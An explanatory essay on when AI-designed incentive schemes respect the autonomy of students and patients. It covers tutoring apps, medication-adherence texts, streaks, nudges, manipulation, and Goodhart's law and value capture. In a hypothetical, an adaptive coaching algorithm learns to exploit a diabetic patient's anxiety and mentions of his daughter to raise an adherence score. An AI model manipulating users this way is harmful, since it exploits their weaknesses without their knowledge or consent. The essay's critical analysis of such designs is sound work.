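# When AI-designed incentive schemes for students and patients respect autonomy

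## What these schemes are and why tutors and health coaches use them

An incentive scheme is a planned set of rewards, losses, scores and prompts meant to change what a person does. The idea is old in education. Ohio State professor Sidney Pressey invented a teaching machine in 1924, and a later version dispensed candy for correct answers, as Laurence Holt recounts in Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem*. Today's schemes run mostly on phones and school laptops. Tutoring software awards points for finished exercises, and health coaches count steps and send texts about medication. A scheme is AI-designed when software, and not only the people who built it, chooses each person's target, reward, message or timing.

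### Incentives, nudges, games and streaks

An incentive changes what a person gains or loses by acting. Knoepke, Portz and Bull's *Case Example From the Nudge Study* cites a trial that removed the copayment, the patient's share of the price, on heart medicines for the year after a heart attack. Adherence, or how closely patients take treatment as agreed, improved by 4 to 6 percent.

A nudge is a prompt or an arrangement of choices that steers behaviour without forbidding any option or changing its price much. For example, Knoepke and colleagues texted heart patients who were late in refilling a prescription, with no penalty for ignoring the text. Some patients got a plain reminder, while others got a message that described what other patients do, told a story or asked for a pledge.

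Gamification is the use of game elements such as points, levels, badges and leaderboards outside games. The University of Utah's *AI paves the way for kids to learn math by teaching it* describes ALTER-Math, an app in which middle schoolers earn points by helping fictional classmates through algebra problems. Such points usually can't be exchanged for anything, and when they work, it is by making progress visible.

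A streak is a count of consecutive days on which a person completed the target behaviour, and one missed day resets it to zero. Someone who has practised fractions for forty days and skips the forty-first goes back to zero, even though she has forgotten nothing she learned. Unlike ordinary points, which only accumulate, a streak can be lost, and the user has more to lose each day she keeps going.

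Real products mix these devices freely: a nudge can warn that a streak is about to end, and a payment can depend on points.

### The loop underneath

In nearly all such schemes, the software detects some behaviour, scores it, chooses and delivers a reward or message, measures the response and adjusts its next choice.

Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, ran the whole loop on a small scale. They gave 60 people with type 2 diabetes electronic pill bottles whose caps logged the date and time of each dose. The log yielded a daily adherence score. For 29 of the patients, an algorithm then assembled each day's text message from five features:

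- whether the wording was positive, negative or neutral
- whether it reported how many days in the past week the patient had taken the medicine
- whether it mentioned loved ones
- whether it reminded or informed
- whether it asked the patient to reflect on something

After the text went out, the cap recorded what happened, and the algorithm updated its estimate of which features worked for which patients. It often picked negative wording early on but later shifted towards positive wording.

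Over six months, the patients who got texts averaged 74.3 percent adherence, against 67.7 percent for the 31 who got none. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap was 13.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 27.1, so the true effect could be very small or very large. Because the comparison group got no texts, the trial doesn't show whether tailored texts work better than any other daily text.

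A reward is what the person receives, such as points, praise or money. The reward signal is the number the algorithm is built to maximise, which in this trial was measured adherence. The algorithm had a reward signal even though the patients' texts carried no payment. Measured adherence was also a proxy, since an opened bottle stood in for a swallowed tablet, and the tablet for better health. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) reports that adaptive health apps frequently use a short-term behavioural proxy as the reward signal, which leaves open whether lasting health improves. The review also warns that a missing response may mean the person has given up on the app, in which case recording it as a neutral result gives the algorithm the wrong feedback.

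Maths tutoring software runs the same loop. It turns a pupil's answers and requests for hints into a mastery level, picks a problem or a word of praise, and records what the pupil does next.

### Three degrees of AI involvement

At the first degree, people write fixed rules and the software carries them out. In the Nudge study, patients whose refill was at least seven days overdue got texts on days 1, 3, 5 and 7, until they collected the medicine. One group also got what the researchers called an AI chatbot. The researchers had scripted its questions about common barriers to taking medicine and the remedies it offered, and it passed anything outside the script to a pharmacist. Because people set the wording and timing in advance, this scheme is not AI-designed in the sense used here.

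At the second degree, an algorithm chooses from a menu that people wrote. The pill-bottle trial and HeartSteps, a research app that encourages walking, are both examples. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) describes how HeartSteps works. At each possible moment for a message, the software uses the time of day, the weather and the person's recent activity to estimate whether a suggestion will help. It then randomises whether to send one, with odds based on that estimate. This type of algorithm, called a contextual bandit, repeatedly picks one of several actions using data about the person and adjusts according to the results. Algorithms already make such choices for large populations. *NudgeRank* (2024) reports a system in Singapore that sent 1.12 million health nudges in twelve weeks. Recipients opened 13.1 percent of them, about three times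 the usual rate.

At the third degree, a model writes the message or sets the target itself. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a system in which a bandit picks the type of message and a language model writes the words, so one product can combine two degrees. The third degree is harder to oversee than the second. A hospital committee can read a library of prewritten texts before any patient sees one, but when a model writes new messages, the committee can only check the model's instructions and a sample of its output.

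### Two users, and what they can refuse

Two invented people will help to keep the argument concrete.

Tess is 13 and behind in maths. Her school uses an AI tutor in her daily remedial period. The tutor gives her points and tracks her streak, and her teacher sees the totals. She can decline to talk to the tutor, but she cannot refuse the period or the software, or keep her mistakes out of the log.

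Pupils who are offered help from an AI tutor often decline it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils in some grades spent mandatory remedial sessions on the practice site Khan Academy. The site's AI tutor, Khanmigo, was available beside each problem and gave hints and asked questions instead of giving answers. In the second year, 96 percent of these pupils messaged it at least once. Yet the median pupil sent it nothing on two-thirds of practice days, and messaged it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. In January 2026, Khan Academy set the tutor to open by default shortly after the page loads, instead of when a pupil clicks on it. Pupils can still ignore it.

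Victor is 58 and has type 2 diabetes. His insurer offers him an AI coach that reads data from a pill bottle and a step counter, texts him daily, and lowers his copayment in months when his score is high. He can decline or quit later, but either way he forgoes the discount, so how free he is to refuse depends partly on how badly he needs the money.

Victor also cannot hide a late refill from his insurer, because it shows in his pharmacy claims. The Nudge study used claims to find patients with a gap in their refills. The researchers then mailed these patients a letter that let them opt out, and treated silence as consent. The first text message also let patients leave by replying STOP. Opting out either way took almost no effort, but the monitoring had begun before patients were told about it.

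### Why designers reach for incentives

The plainest reason for using these schemes is that most people don't use the tools as recommended. Holt's article named this pattern in schools the five-percent problem. In 2022 three Khan Academy researchers published a study of 99 school districts. Pupils who used the site for at least 30 minutes a week, as recommended, gained 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of the spread of test scores), comparable to several months of extra schooling. 4.7 percent of pupils used it that much. Holt compares this to a doctor who prescribes a drug to 100 patients and finds that 95 did not take it as directed.

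Lack of motivation is only one of the explanations he collects. A Harvard study of DreamBox, a rival product, found that differences in use depended more on teachers and schools than on pupils' preferences. Some programs also suit struggling pupils poorly. One researcher watched a seventh-grader click every answer in turn because she did not understand the instruction to "isolate the variable", and the program gave her no way to look the word up. In another classroom, the software's scoring gave pupils an incentive to avoid help they needed. It treated watching an explanatory video as taking a hint and deducted points, so few pupils watched.

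Recent figures on AI tutors are similar, though they depend on the measure of use. In the 2025-26 school year, about 6,000 middle schoolers in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to Goblins, a maths site with an AI tutor that talks, types and draws on a shared whiteboard. The education reporter Jill Barshay (2026) gives two measures of use in *Same researcher, opposite results*. Half the pupils solved at least two problems a week, which is high for such software, but only 6 percent used it for half an hour a week, the more common recommendation. Pupils who reached two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the state's year-end test than similar pupils who did less. The study cannot show that Goblins caused the difference, since keener pupils may both practise more and test better. A points target of two problems a week based on this result would therefore rest on a correlation.

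Setting time aside does not solve the problem either. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI reading tutor in two school districts where pupils were supposed to have two half-hour sessions a week. Among children who worked without a human helper, 39 percent in one district and 47 percent in the other never opened it, and average use was 2 and 5 minutes a week, respectively. Adding a person to encourage them raised use by 1 to 4 minutes and did not improve reading scores. Because the children used the tutor so little, the study is weak evidence about what heavier use would do.

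In Tennessee the mandatory sessions did get pupils to practise, and maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Earlier studies of Khan Academy without an AI tutor had found similar gains. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that low engagement holds AI tutoring back more than lack of access does. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, had drawn the same lesson, and in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* he gives low use as the reason his organisation rebuilt the tutor into practice itself. He also told Barshay, for her article *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (2026), that he plans to reward pupils for using the help they had turned down. They would get "credit" for using Khanmigo after a mistake, so that a second attempt with its help counts towards the correct answers they need. More use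 is a doubtful goal in itself, though, because an AI assistant lowered college students' grades in a University of Maryland trial that Barshay also covers.

In medicine too, people often don't take treatments that work. *Improving medication adherence in type 2 diabetes* (Highton, Funnell and colleagues, 2025) puts non-adherence among people with the disease at 38 percent worldwide. Researchers usually call patients adherent if they take at least 80 percent of prescribed doses, and often estimate this from the share of days for which patients had a supply of medicine. A better-known figure from the World Health Organization, that half of long-term medication goes untaken, is less reliable. A meta-analysis of 328 studies found average adherence of 79 percent, and results vary with the drug, the period and the method of measurement.

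The consequences look serious under any of these figures. Highton and colleagues cite a 28 percent lower risk of death among patients who took their oral diabetes drugs reliably. *Clinical and economic consequences of medication nonadherence* (Achterbosch, Aksoy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 systematic reviews and found links between nonadherence and deaths, hospital admissions and costs across many diseases. It cites an OECD estimate of 200,000 deaths and €125 billion in avoidable spending a year in Europe. Most of this evidence is observational. People who take tablets reliably may also eat better or be less depressed, so some of the difference in survival probably has other causes.

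Payers have their own financial motive for these schemes. One American analysis that Highton and colleagues cite projected that raising adherence by 1 percent among 1,000 people with diabetes would save $65,464 over three years. Victor's insurer would therefore want his score to rise even if he didn't want it to.

Victor may have reasons for missing doses. Some patients forget, and a text at breakfast suits them. Others fear hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), cannot afford the medicine or distrust the doctor. A discount that gets a frightened patient to take the tablet improves his score without addressing his fear, which may be justified. The World Health Organization defines adherence in terms of "agreed recommendations", but a pill bottle cannot record whether the patient agreed.

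Tess's silence is just as hard to interpret. Oreopoulos and Low suspect habit, a preference for whatever is easiest now, and reluctance to ask for help, all of which she might be glad to overcome. She may also have tried a tutor that answers questions with questions and decided that it wasted her time. In either case, the dashboard shows the same low number and the scheme pushes her to use the tutor. The push may help her do what she already means to do if she wants to get better at maths, but if she has considered the tutor and rejected it, the same points and prompts pressure her to abandon her own decision. When does steering people this way respect them?

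## What respecting autonomy requires of an incentive

In philosophy, autonomy usually means governing one's own conduct by goals and reasons one accepts on reflection. In *Optimization of What?* (2021), an article on commercial health apps, the philosopher Marijn Sax gives the standard version, in which an autonomous person can weigh her wishes, values and circumstances, decide how to act, and check whether the wishes she acts on are really her own. By this standard, Victor acts autonomously if he skips a tablet because he has weighed the risk of low blood sugar, but not if he forgets it.

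Writers on behavioural policy use "autonomy" more loosely. *Individual Autonomy and Public Deliberation in Behavioral Public Policy* finds three meanings in their work: freedom of choice, agency (roughly, being the one who decides), and self-constitution, which includes the ability to reason about one's own goals and identity. Much of the disagreement over nudges and incentives arises because authors want to protect different kinds of autonomy.

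Rational persuasion, which means openly offering someone reasons and letting her weigh them, seldom threatens autonomy. Coercion nearly always does, because it means arranging matters so that she has no reasonable choice but to comply. Most of what AI tutors and health coaches do falls between the two, where standards for respecting autonomy conflict.

### Steering with the options left open

The most permissive standard comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argue in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003) that an institution may steer people towards what is good for them if it forces nobody. One of their main examples is the American workplace pension. In a study they cite, 49 percent of new employees enrolled when they had to return a form to join, and 86 percent did when the employer enrolled everyone who didn't opt out. Employees had the same options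 under both rules, so on this view nobody lost any freedom.

Steering must leave people better off as well as keep their options open, since even a casino forces nobody to play. Thaler and Sunstein have changed their view of who judges whether people are better off. In 2003 they wanted to measure welfare "as objectively as possible", and they counted a choice as inferior if the person would change it given complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, they instead aimed to make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) defends this wording and compares a good nudge to a satnav, which picks the route but leaves the destination to the driver.

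One of his cases is close to Victor's. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicines but sometimes forgets. When his doctor texts him, he takes the medicines, and he is very glad of the texts, which serve a goal he had before they began.

Sunstein adds people who know they lack self-control, such as a smoker who has long wanted to quit and does so after graphic warnings appear on the packet. Steering can help such people do what they already want, which is probably the best reply to the charge that these schemes push people around. Thaler and Sunstein describe a savings plan that works this way, in which employees sign up in advance for contributions that go up with each pay rise and can leave at any time. At the first company to use it, those who joined raised their savings from 3.5 to 11.6 percent of their pay in a little over two years, and very few dropped out. They had all chosen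 to join, though, so the low dropout rate doesn't show how their colleagues would feel about a plan that enrolled them without asking.

It is less clear how many people want this kind of help. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 percent said they did. But he began the question by telling them that many people believe they have one, and a person can admit to eating too much without wanting an app to supervise her meals.

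The test gives no clear answer when the nudge itself creates the preference. Sunstein imagines Mary, who is enrolled in a cheap health plan by default, likes it and stays. If the default had been an expensive plan, she would have liked that one and stayed too. Because Mary would approve of either plan, the designer cannot use her approval to choose between them. Sunstein concedes this, and in such cases he would look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, thinks the problem is more fundamental. Behavioural economists have found that people have no stable ranking of their options, yet Thaler and Sunstein use a purified version of that ranking as their standard of a correct choice.

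Software that adapts to its users makes this worse. A walking app could raise a user's step target a little every week until she feels guilty on any day below 12,000 steps and is grateful to the app for it. Her gratitude is some evidence that the app has served her interests, but it would be stronger evidence if she had wanted something like this beforehand.

### Control over the decision itself

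The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010, quoted in Collins, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, 2018) object that people can keep all their options and still lose some autonomy, which they take to be the control people have "over their own evaluations and deliberation". An employer who opens a voluntary pension plan gives her staff a new option to consider, but if she designs the enrolment rules around their inertia, she gets the result she wants partly because they don't consider it.

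Hausman and Welch compare a seat-belt law with an imaginary government scheme that flashes the words "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for viewers to notice. They think the flash could be the greater threat to liberty in the broad sense, even though only the law carries a punishment. The driver who grudgingly buckles up knows what the state wants and chooses to comply, but the viewer who reaches for a toothbrush does not know that anyone has influenced him.

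Thaler and Sunstein reply that some steering is unavoidable. A cafeteria director, for example, has to put the food in some order. She can pick the order that is best for her customers, a random order, or the order that will make them as fat as possible, and nobody would recommend the last two. Hausman and Welch agree that shaping a choice must be permissible when something was bound to shape it anyway. They also do not object to devices that slow people down without favouring an option, such as cooling-off periods. But they think deliberate shaping still imposes one person's will on another, even when chance would have influenced the decision just as much.

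The argument that nudges are unavoidable covers less of an AI-designed scheme than of a cafeteria. Khan Academy had to decide whether its tutor would start open or closed, but nobody has to text Victor every day, count Tess's consecutive days of practice or tie a discount to a score. A designer who adds these features needs another justification. Sunstein's *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015) offers one, arguing that some nudges promote autonomy and that some free people's limited time and attention for what matters most to them. A patient who no longer has to keep his tablets in mind all day has more attention for other things.

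### Incentives as a use of power

A nudge, by definition, does not change the price of an option much, so payments and discounts need a separate defence. The usual one is that a payment is a trade, which both sides enter freely because both expect to gain. In *Ethics and Incentives*, the political theorist Ruth Grant (2006) finds this defence inadequate because she treats incentives as a form of power, one of the ways in which some people get others to do what they want. The only ethical question about a trade is whether both sides agreed to it, but Grant judges incentives, as uses of power, by their purpose and their effect on character as well as their voluntariness.

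In the Russell Sage Foundation's *An Interview with Ruth Grant*, about her 2011 book *Strings Attached*, Grant explains that having a choice is not enough, since even mice in a maze can choose between left and right. An incentive can treat people as similarly reactive and malleable, and they may notice. Grant cites studies in which people felt insulted when rewards were used to micromanage them or to replace persuasion, and in which paying for blood reduced the number of people willing to give it. She became interested in the subject partly because incentives in her child's classroom made the child feel manipulated.

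Grant told the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, that it is a mistake to rank coercion lowest, bargaining in the middle and persuasion highest, as people tend to do. Fraud is a form of persuasion, and enforcing just laws takes coercion. She doesn't conclude that incentives are bad or that persuasion is always better.

A choice can fail to be voluntary because of coercion or undue inducement, which are separate wrongs. A coercive threat removes options by making the alternatives so bad that only compliance is reasonable. Undue inducement adds an option, but the offer is so tempting that a person's need or excitement distorts how she weighs it, and she accepts a serious risk against her better judgement.

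Philosophers since Robert Nozick have distinguished threats from offers by asking what the person could otherwise have expected. Victor's discount is an offer if his copayment would have stayed the same without the scheme. If the insurer first raised everyone's copayment and then lowered it for those who accepted the coach, Victor would face something much closer to a threat, even if the insurer called it a discount.

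The size of a payment does not by itself make it undue. Grant considers researchers who offer poor people large sums to join a study. If participants only fill in a questionnaire, nobody would really worry. If they undergo painful and invasive procedures, she first asks whether the researchers should be doing this to anyone. Similarly, a generous payment for a daily walk is harmless for most people, while a much smaller one could be undue if it led Victor to keep taking a drug that was making his blood sugar dangerously low.

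### Manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which means deliberately swaying someone's decision by exploiting her weaknesses in a way she is not conscious of and could not easily discover. It needs neither a threat nor a tempting offer. A manipulator can lie, as when someone who wants the house cleaned falsely tells his partner that her mother is coming to visit. But he can also exploit guilt, desire or the tendency to follow the crowd without saying anything untrue. People who find out later feel played because they did not understand their own motives at the time.

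Only some nudges are manipulative by this definition. A nutrition label is not, because it is in plain sight and helps people think. Putting the healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, since it relies on a bias and is meant to work without the customer noticing. Susser and colleagues add that the benefit may still justify the placement.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term hypernudge for digital steering that uses data about each person to keep rearranging the choices she sees, whereas a cafeteria shows everyone the same shelves. Sax's dissertation *Between Empowerment and Manipulation* (2021) explains that the new element is continuous experimentation. Designers of a physical space had to study people first and then build something permanent, but an app can record how each user responds, change what she sees and record her response to the change. Users may know generally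 that this happens, but they rarely know what the company has learned about them, and it learns more each time they return. The algorithm in the pill-bottle trial did a mild version of this when it learned which wording worked for which patient.

Susser and colleagues think that telling users everything would at least end the manipulation, because someone who knows what another person is doing can take that into account when she decides. Sax disagrees. He imagines a former data scientist at the meditation app Headspace who knows all of the company's techniques and uses the app herself. She could explain which of her insecurities it had identified and why an offer arrived when it did, and she might still pay for the subscription. He therefore thinks that people can be manipulated even when they know how it is done, and he sets four conditions for manipulation. The influence must be intentional.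 It must serve the manipulator's own ends, with the target's interests counting only so far as they are useful to those ends. It must target some characteristic that the manipulator can exploit. And the manipulator must never announce it, though the target may find out.

Commercial health apps can meet all four, in his view, because they earn more when people use them more. In 2018 Headspace advertised for an analyst to identify "key levers for new user growth, retention, and revenue". Sax reads this as a sign that the company tuned the app mainly to increase use, though he admits that a job advertisement proves nothing about what employees do. Time spent in an app is also a poor measure of health. A calorie counter designed to keep users coming back can harm people with a history of eating disorders.

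However, an honest coaching app needs much the same knowledge and access as one built to sell Victor a premium plan. To support him well, it has to know when he forgets, what worries him and which messages he answers, and it has to reach him at the right moment. Sax therefore says that the conditions for empowering users largely overlap with the conditions for manipulating them. Because you can't tell from an app's features which it is doing, he looks at how the company uses them, and above all at whether it maximises use indiscriminately. He also suggests that a company collecting such data has a duty of care not to target people's health-related weaknesses for commercial ends. It could even use its profiles to decide whom to leave alone.

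### Feeling autonomous

Psychologists ask users whether they feel free, often with the help of self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. The theory holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with others) to thrive. *Advancing Gamification Research and Practice with Three Underexplored Ideas in Self-Determination Theory* applies it to points, badges and similar devices. Autonomy here is the feeling that one's actions are self-chosen and self-endorsed. Motivation runs along a scale from controlled to autonomous. At the controlled end, people act for a reward or to avoid punishment, and a little further along, to protect their self-esteem. Towards the autonomous end, they act because they value the activity, and finally because they enjoy it.

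A person's motivation can become more or less autonomous over time. A girl who practises the violin because her parents reward her may come to love music, and a boy who chose the instrument for its beauty may come to see practice as a chore if his teacher is overbearing. In the theory, what matters is how the person perceives an event, whatever the designer intended, so the same feedback can make one pupil feel encouraged and another feel controlled.

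So the psychological need concerns an experience, whereas the philosophical ideal concerns how a decision came about, and either can be met without the other. Someone who doesn't know that a company is steering her will not feel steered, and may sincerely report that the choice was her own. The gamification article notes that a sense of choice is sometimes sufficient without real choice. If a tutor let Tess pick her avatar and the order of her exercises while an algorithm set her target and timed every prompt, she might well report more autonomy on a questionnaire. Conversely, a patient may resent a frank explanation of his blood results as pressure, though his doctor has given him only reasons.

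Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that people can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that anyone who says a technology reduces autonomy has to test this empirically. They may be right about manipulation's effect on autonomy, but an operator can fail to respect someone's autonomy without reducing it, just as someone can lie without being believed.

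### Five questions

No single standard captures everything these authors care about. Their concerns can be put as five questions about any incentive scheme:

1. Is the goal one the person accepts? This is Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves", asked before the scheme starts as well as afterwards. Grant's standard of purpose adds that whoever runs the scheme must have a legitimate aim of their own.
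2. Does the scheme work in the open? The question comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, and from Hausman and Welch's worry about influence that bypasses deliberation.
3. Can the person refuse it cheaply? Thaler and Sunstein require open options, and Grant requires voluntariness. Coercion fails here, and so does an offer that someone is too desperate to turn down.
4. Does it avoid exploiting weakness? Both accounts of manipulation include this condition.
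5. Does it leave the person's own motives and abilities intact? This is Grant's concern with character, and self-determination theory offers a way to study part of it. A reward can fail the test by weakening someone's interest in the activity, and a score can fail it through what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, when an outside measure comes to dominate her own reasoning about what matters.

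Thaler and Sunstein accept using employees' inertia to get them into a pension, but Hausman and Welch would count this against the scheme under the fourth question. Susser and colleagues distinguish exploiting a weakness from correcting for it. A reminder text at breakfast corrects for forgetfulness, whereas a warning at eleven at night that a streak is about to end exploits the fear of loss, even if the user is pleased the next day that she kept the streak going.

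Sax also disagrees with Susser and colleagues about whether a manipulator can mean well. Sax defines manipulation as self-serving, so a hospital that secretly exploited a patient's fears purely for the patient's good would not be manipulating him. Susser and colleagues would call this manipulation. Their definition suits schools and hospitals better, because staff there often do mean well, and patients and pupils still have a claim to know what staff are doing.

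Secrecy gets less attention in medicine than one might expect. Shang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Dimensions of Healthcare Nudges*, reviewed 23 studies and found that 22 raised concerns about autonomy but only 4 discussed informed consent and transparency. These studies were more favorable to nudges that prompt reflection than to covert defaults.

A scheme with a bad answer to one of the five questions may still be justified if its benefit is large enough. But good answers to the other four don't fix the bad one. For example, if someone needs the money too much to refuse a payment, that remains a problem however openly the insurer describes the payment.

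### When the user is a child

Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, uses the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's definition of paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, for her own good. Such interference needs a special justification when the person is an adult, but it is an ordinary part of bringing up a child. Thaler and Sunstein evidently think that putting fruit before the desserts in a school cafeteria is not fundamentally different from doing so in one for adults. That may be true of fruit, but compulsory maths is a stronger measure, and few people would impose it on adults.

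A child's goals are still forming. If a 13-year-old says she has no use for algebra, her judgement is an unreliable guide to what is good for her, because at 25 she may wish that someone had insisted. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a child's right to an open future, meaning that adults should protect choices she will only be able to make when she is grown. Learning maths serves that right because it keeps many careers within reach, while raising a vendor's usage figures does not. Adults choosing a goal for a child should therefore first ask whether they could justify it to her by the range of lives she may come to want. Her own opinion should already count for a good deal at 13, and for more as she gets older.

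Authority over a goal does not justify every means of reaching it. Sax discusses a mother who says she "manipulated" her daughter into staying home to do her homework. He does not call this manipulation in the moral sense, because the mother cares about the girl. A software company cannot use that excuse just because its users' parents can. A school has a stronger claim to it, but a teacher with thirty pupils and a dashboard knows much less about Tess than her mother does.

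The question about weakness should be applied more strictly to children. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report, based on internal documents, that Facebook could detect when teenage users felt "stressed", "stupid" or "useless". The company said it had never used this to target advertisements. A tutor that records every mistake and hesitation could plausibly detect similar feelings in Tess, and its records might show that she practises more when she feels stupid.

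The last question matters most for a pupil, since one purpose of school is to make her able to run her own life. If prompts get her through a year of fractions but she never learns to start work without them, the school has partly failed in that purpose.

### One reminder, two people

Suppose Victor and Tess get the same text every day at half past four: "You haven't done today's yet. Start now?" Victor's text reminds him to take his tablet. He asked his coach for it, and in this example no discount depends on it. Tess's text reminds her to do her maths practice, and her school switched it on for her whole year group.

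These questions are easy to answer for Victor. He chose the goal and the time, he can see how the text works, and he can stop it with a one-word reply, without penalty. The text makes up for his forgetfulness without exploiting it. He may come to depend on it, as he does on his alarm clock, but there is no reason to think he would rather put his effort into remembering his tablets.

The school chose Tess's goal, which is within its authority provided the practice teaches her something she lacks. She can see the text reminder but not why it comes at half past four. If the software picked that time because pupils respond most when they are bored on the bus, her teacher could tell her so in one sentence. Refusing is harder, because she cannot turn the reminder off, and if she ignores it, her teacher will see the missing practice. The school could let her mute the reminder or move it to an hour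 she prefers, while still requiring the work.

The text also makes sense only if she has forgotten to practice. If she is avoiding practice because she is stuck, a daily reminder nags her without solving the problem, and an offer of help would serve her better. Victor may be happy to keep his reminder for life, but hers should probably become rarer as she learns to plan her own afternoons.

Suppose Victor's coach can rewrite its messages, and learns that he responds fastest to ones that mention his daughter and arrive on evenings when he seems anxious. His adherence goes up. Victor agreed to use the coach, but Kühler argues that general consent to an app does not necessarily cover each influence, least of all one the user doesn't know about. He compares it to letting a friend give you advice. You could still object if the friend secretly influenced you or hid good options from you for your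 own good. Victor asked for a reminder at half past four, and he could fairly say that he never agreed to messages that use his anxiety and his daughter to get him to respond.

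## Whose goal the scheme serves, and what happens when it becomes a score

An algorithm built to maximise Victor's adherence score will learn to play on his anxiety if doing so raises the score, even if nobody at his insurer decides that it should. Victor may fully accept the goal of taking his tablets, but the algorithm maximises a score that somebody else chose.

### From an aim to a dashboard

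Joan, another invented user, wants to speak Spanish with her son's in-laws. Her app can't measure that, so it counts lessons and awards points for them. The company behind the app runs its business on how many people open it each day and how many return the next, not on her points. Similarly, Victor wants to stay well, but his pill bottle counts how often it is opened, and his insurer tracks how much he costs.

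Something can go wrong at each step. Joan's lessons may teach her to recognise sentences on a screen but not to follow a grandmother who talks fast. Someone who taps through one easy exercise adds as much to a count of daily users as someone who studies for an hour. Victor's costs would fall if he became healthier, but also if the coach discouraged him from seeing a doctor.

Proxies are still useful, since without one Joan could hardly tell from week to week whether she was making progress. A proxy can also work well for years if nobody tries hard to raise it. It tends to fail once a person or an algorithm sets out to maximise it, because the easiest way to raise the number is often not the one its designers intended. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart.

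### Ten minutes of Spanish

Suppose Joan has ten minutes a day. She can do five short reviews of words she already knows well, at 10 points each, or one hard lesson on the past tense for 20 points. Measure learning by the number of new phrases she can still use a month later. With invented figures, her choice looks like this:

| | Five easy reviews | One hard lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 50 | 20 |
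| New phrases she can still use in a month | 1 | 6 |
| Daily users the company counts | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that she returns the next day | 90% | 85% |

After thirty days of reviews, she has earned 1,500 points and learned 30 phrases. Thirty hard lessons would have earned her 600 points but taught her 180 phrases, without changing the company's user count.

Suppose the company tries each option on 10,000 learners. The next day, 9,000 of the review group and 8,500 of the hard-lesson group return, so a team that judges features by retention will choose the reviews. But the hard-lesson group learned 60,000 phrases on the day of the trial, while the review group learned 10,000.

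The team can fairly reply that people who leave learn nothing more. If the chance of returning stays the same every day, a learner on reviews lasts 10 days on average and leaves with 10 phrases, while a learner on hard lessons lasts 6.7 days and leaves with 40. Reviews would teach more only if fewer than 40 percent of learners on hard lessons returned each day. That might happen with real learners, and reviewing half-forgotten words is worth more than I have assumed for words Joan knows well. But the company can't find out which option teaches more unless it measures learning in the same test.

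It could also raise the hard lesson to 60 points. That would help until Joan discovered that she could guess her way through it.

Some real learners describe much the same choice. Hadi Mogavi, Haq and colleagues (2022), in *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning*, analysed more than 30,000 posts and comments from the forums of the language app Duolingo and interviewed 15 users. Some forum users complained when Duolingo added new lessons, because these delayed their next rewards. One interviewee spent nights "XP farming", collecting experience points for their own sake, and came to see "real learning as an obstacle to my success in gamification". The study can't show how common this is, because the researchers searched the forums for words such as "cheat" and "misuse" and interviewed only people who said they had misused the game elements.

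### Value capture

Joan may take the 50 points on a tired evening and know perfectly well that she is learning little. It is more worrying if she stops noticing the difference. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, sets three conditions for this:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Their surroundings present an explicit version of some value, typically one that is simplified, standardised or expressed as a number.
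3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their practical reasoning in that part of life.

Nguyen opens with a relative of his who went on a European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it offered too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily goal. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

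Using a proxy is different when it is under one's own control. Someone who wants to feel less clumsy and more capable can adopt a step count as a rule of thumb, because "feel less clumsy" is hard to act on when she is busy. After a few months she asks whether her body feels better, and then keeps the step count, adds other goals or drops it. During those months she may chase steps as keenly as the couple on holiday, but unlike them, she sometimes checks whether the steps are giving her what she wanted and will act on the answer.

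Capture can be hard to detect from what people say. In what Nguyen calls application capture, a person still describes her values the same way but uses the metric to judge how she is doing. Joan could sincerely say in a survey that she wants to talk to her in-laws, and still pick every evening's exercise by its points. A better check would be to see what she does when the option that earns more points teaches her less Spanish, as in the ten-minute choice.

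A person can also respond to a score without being captured by it. In the Tanner Humanities Center's *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, a podcast interview about his 2026 book *The Score*, Nguyen gives the example of someone who works for money to support a family and make art. The money is an ordinary incentive because she can still ask how much of her life it is worth. Tess may be in this position too, doing the easiest exercises because her teacher sees the totals while thinking the scheme silly. But she can't leave, and Nguyen regards that as the main difference between games and institutional scores, since a student can't opt out of her grade average the way someone who dislikes poker can play chess instead.

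### Why agreeing to it doesn't settle the matter

Joan may have chosen the app because the points would get her to practise. Nguyen accepts that people do this knowingly, and that it can help them overcome weakness of will. Their consent doesn't remove his worry, because it is about the value they end up with, however they came to hold it.

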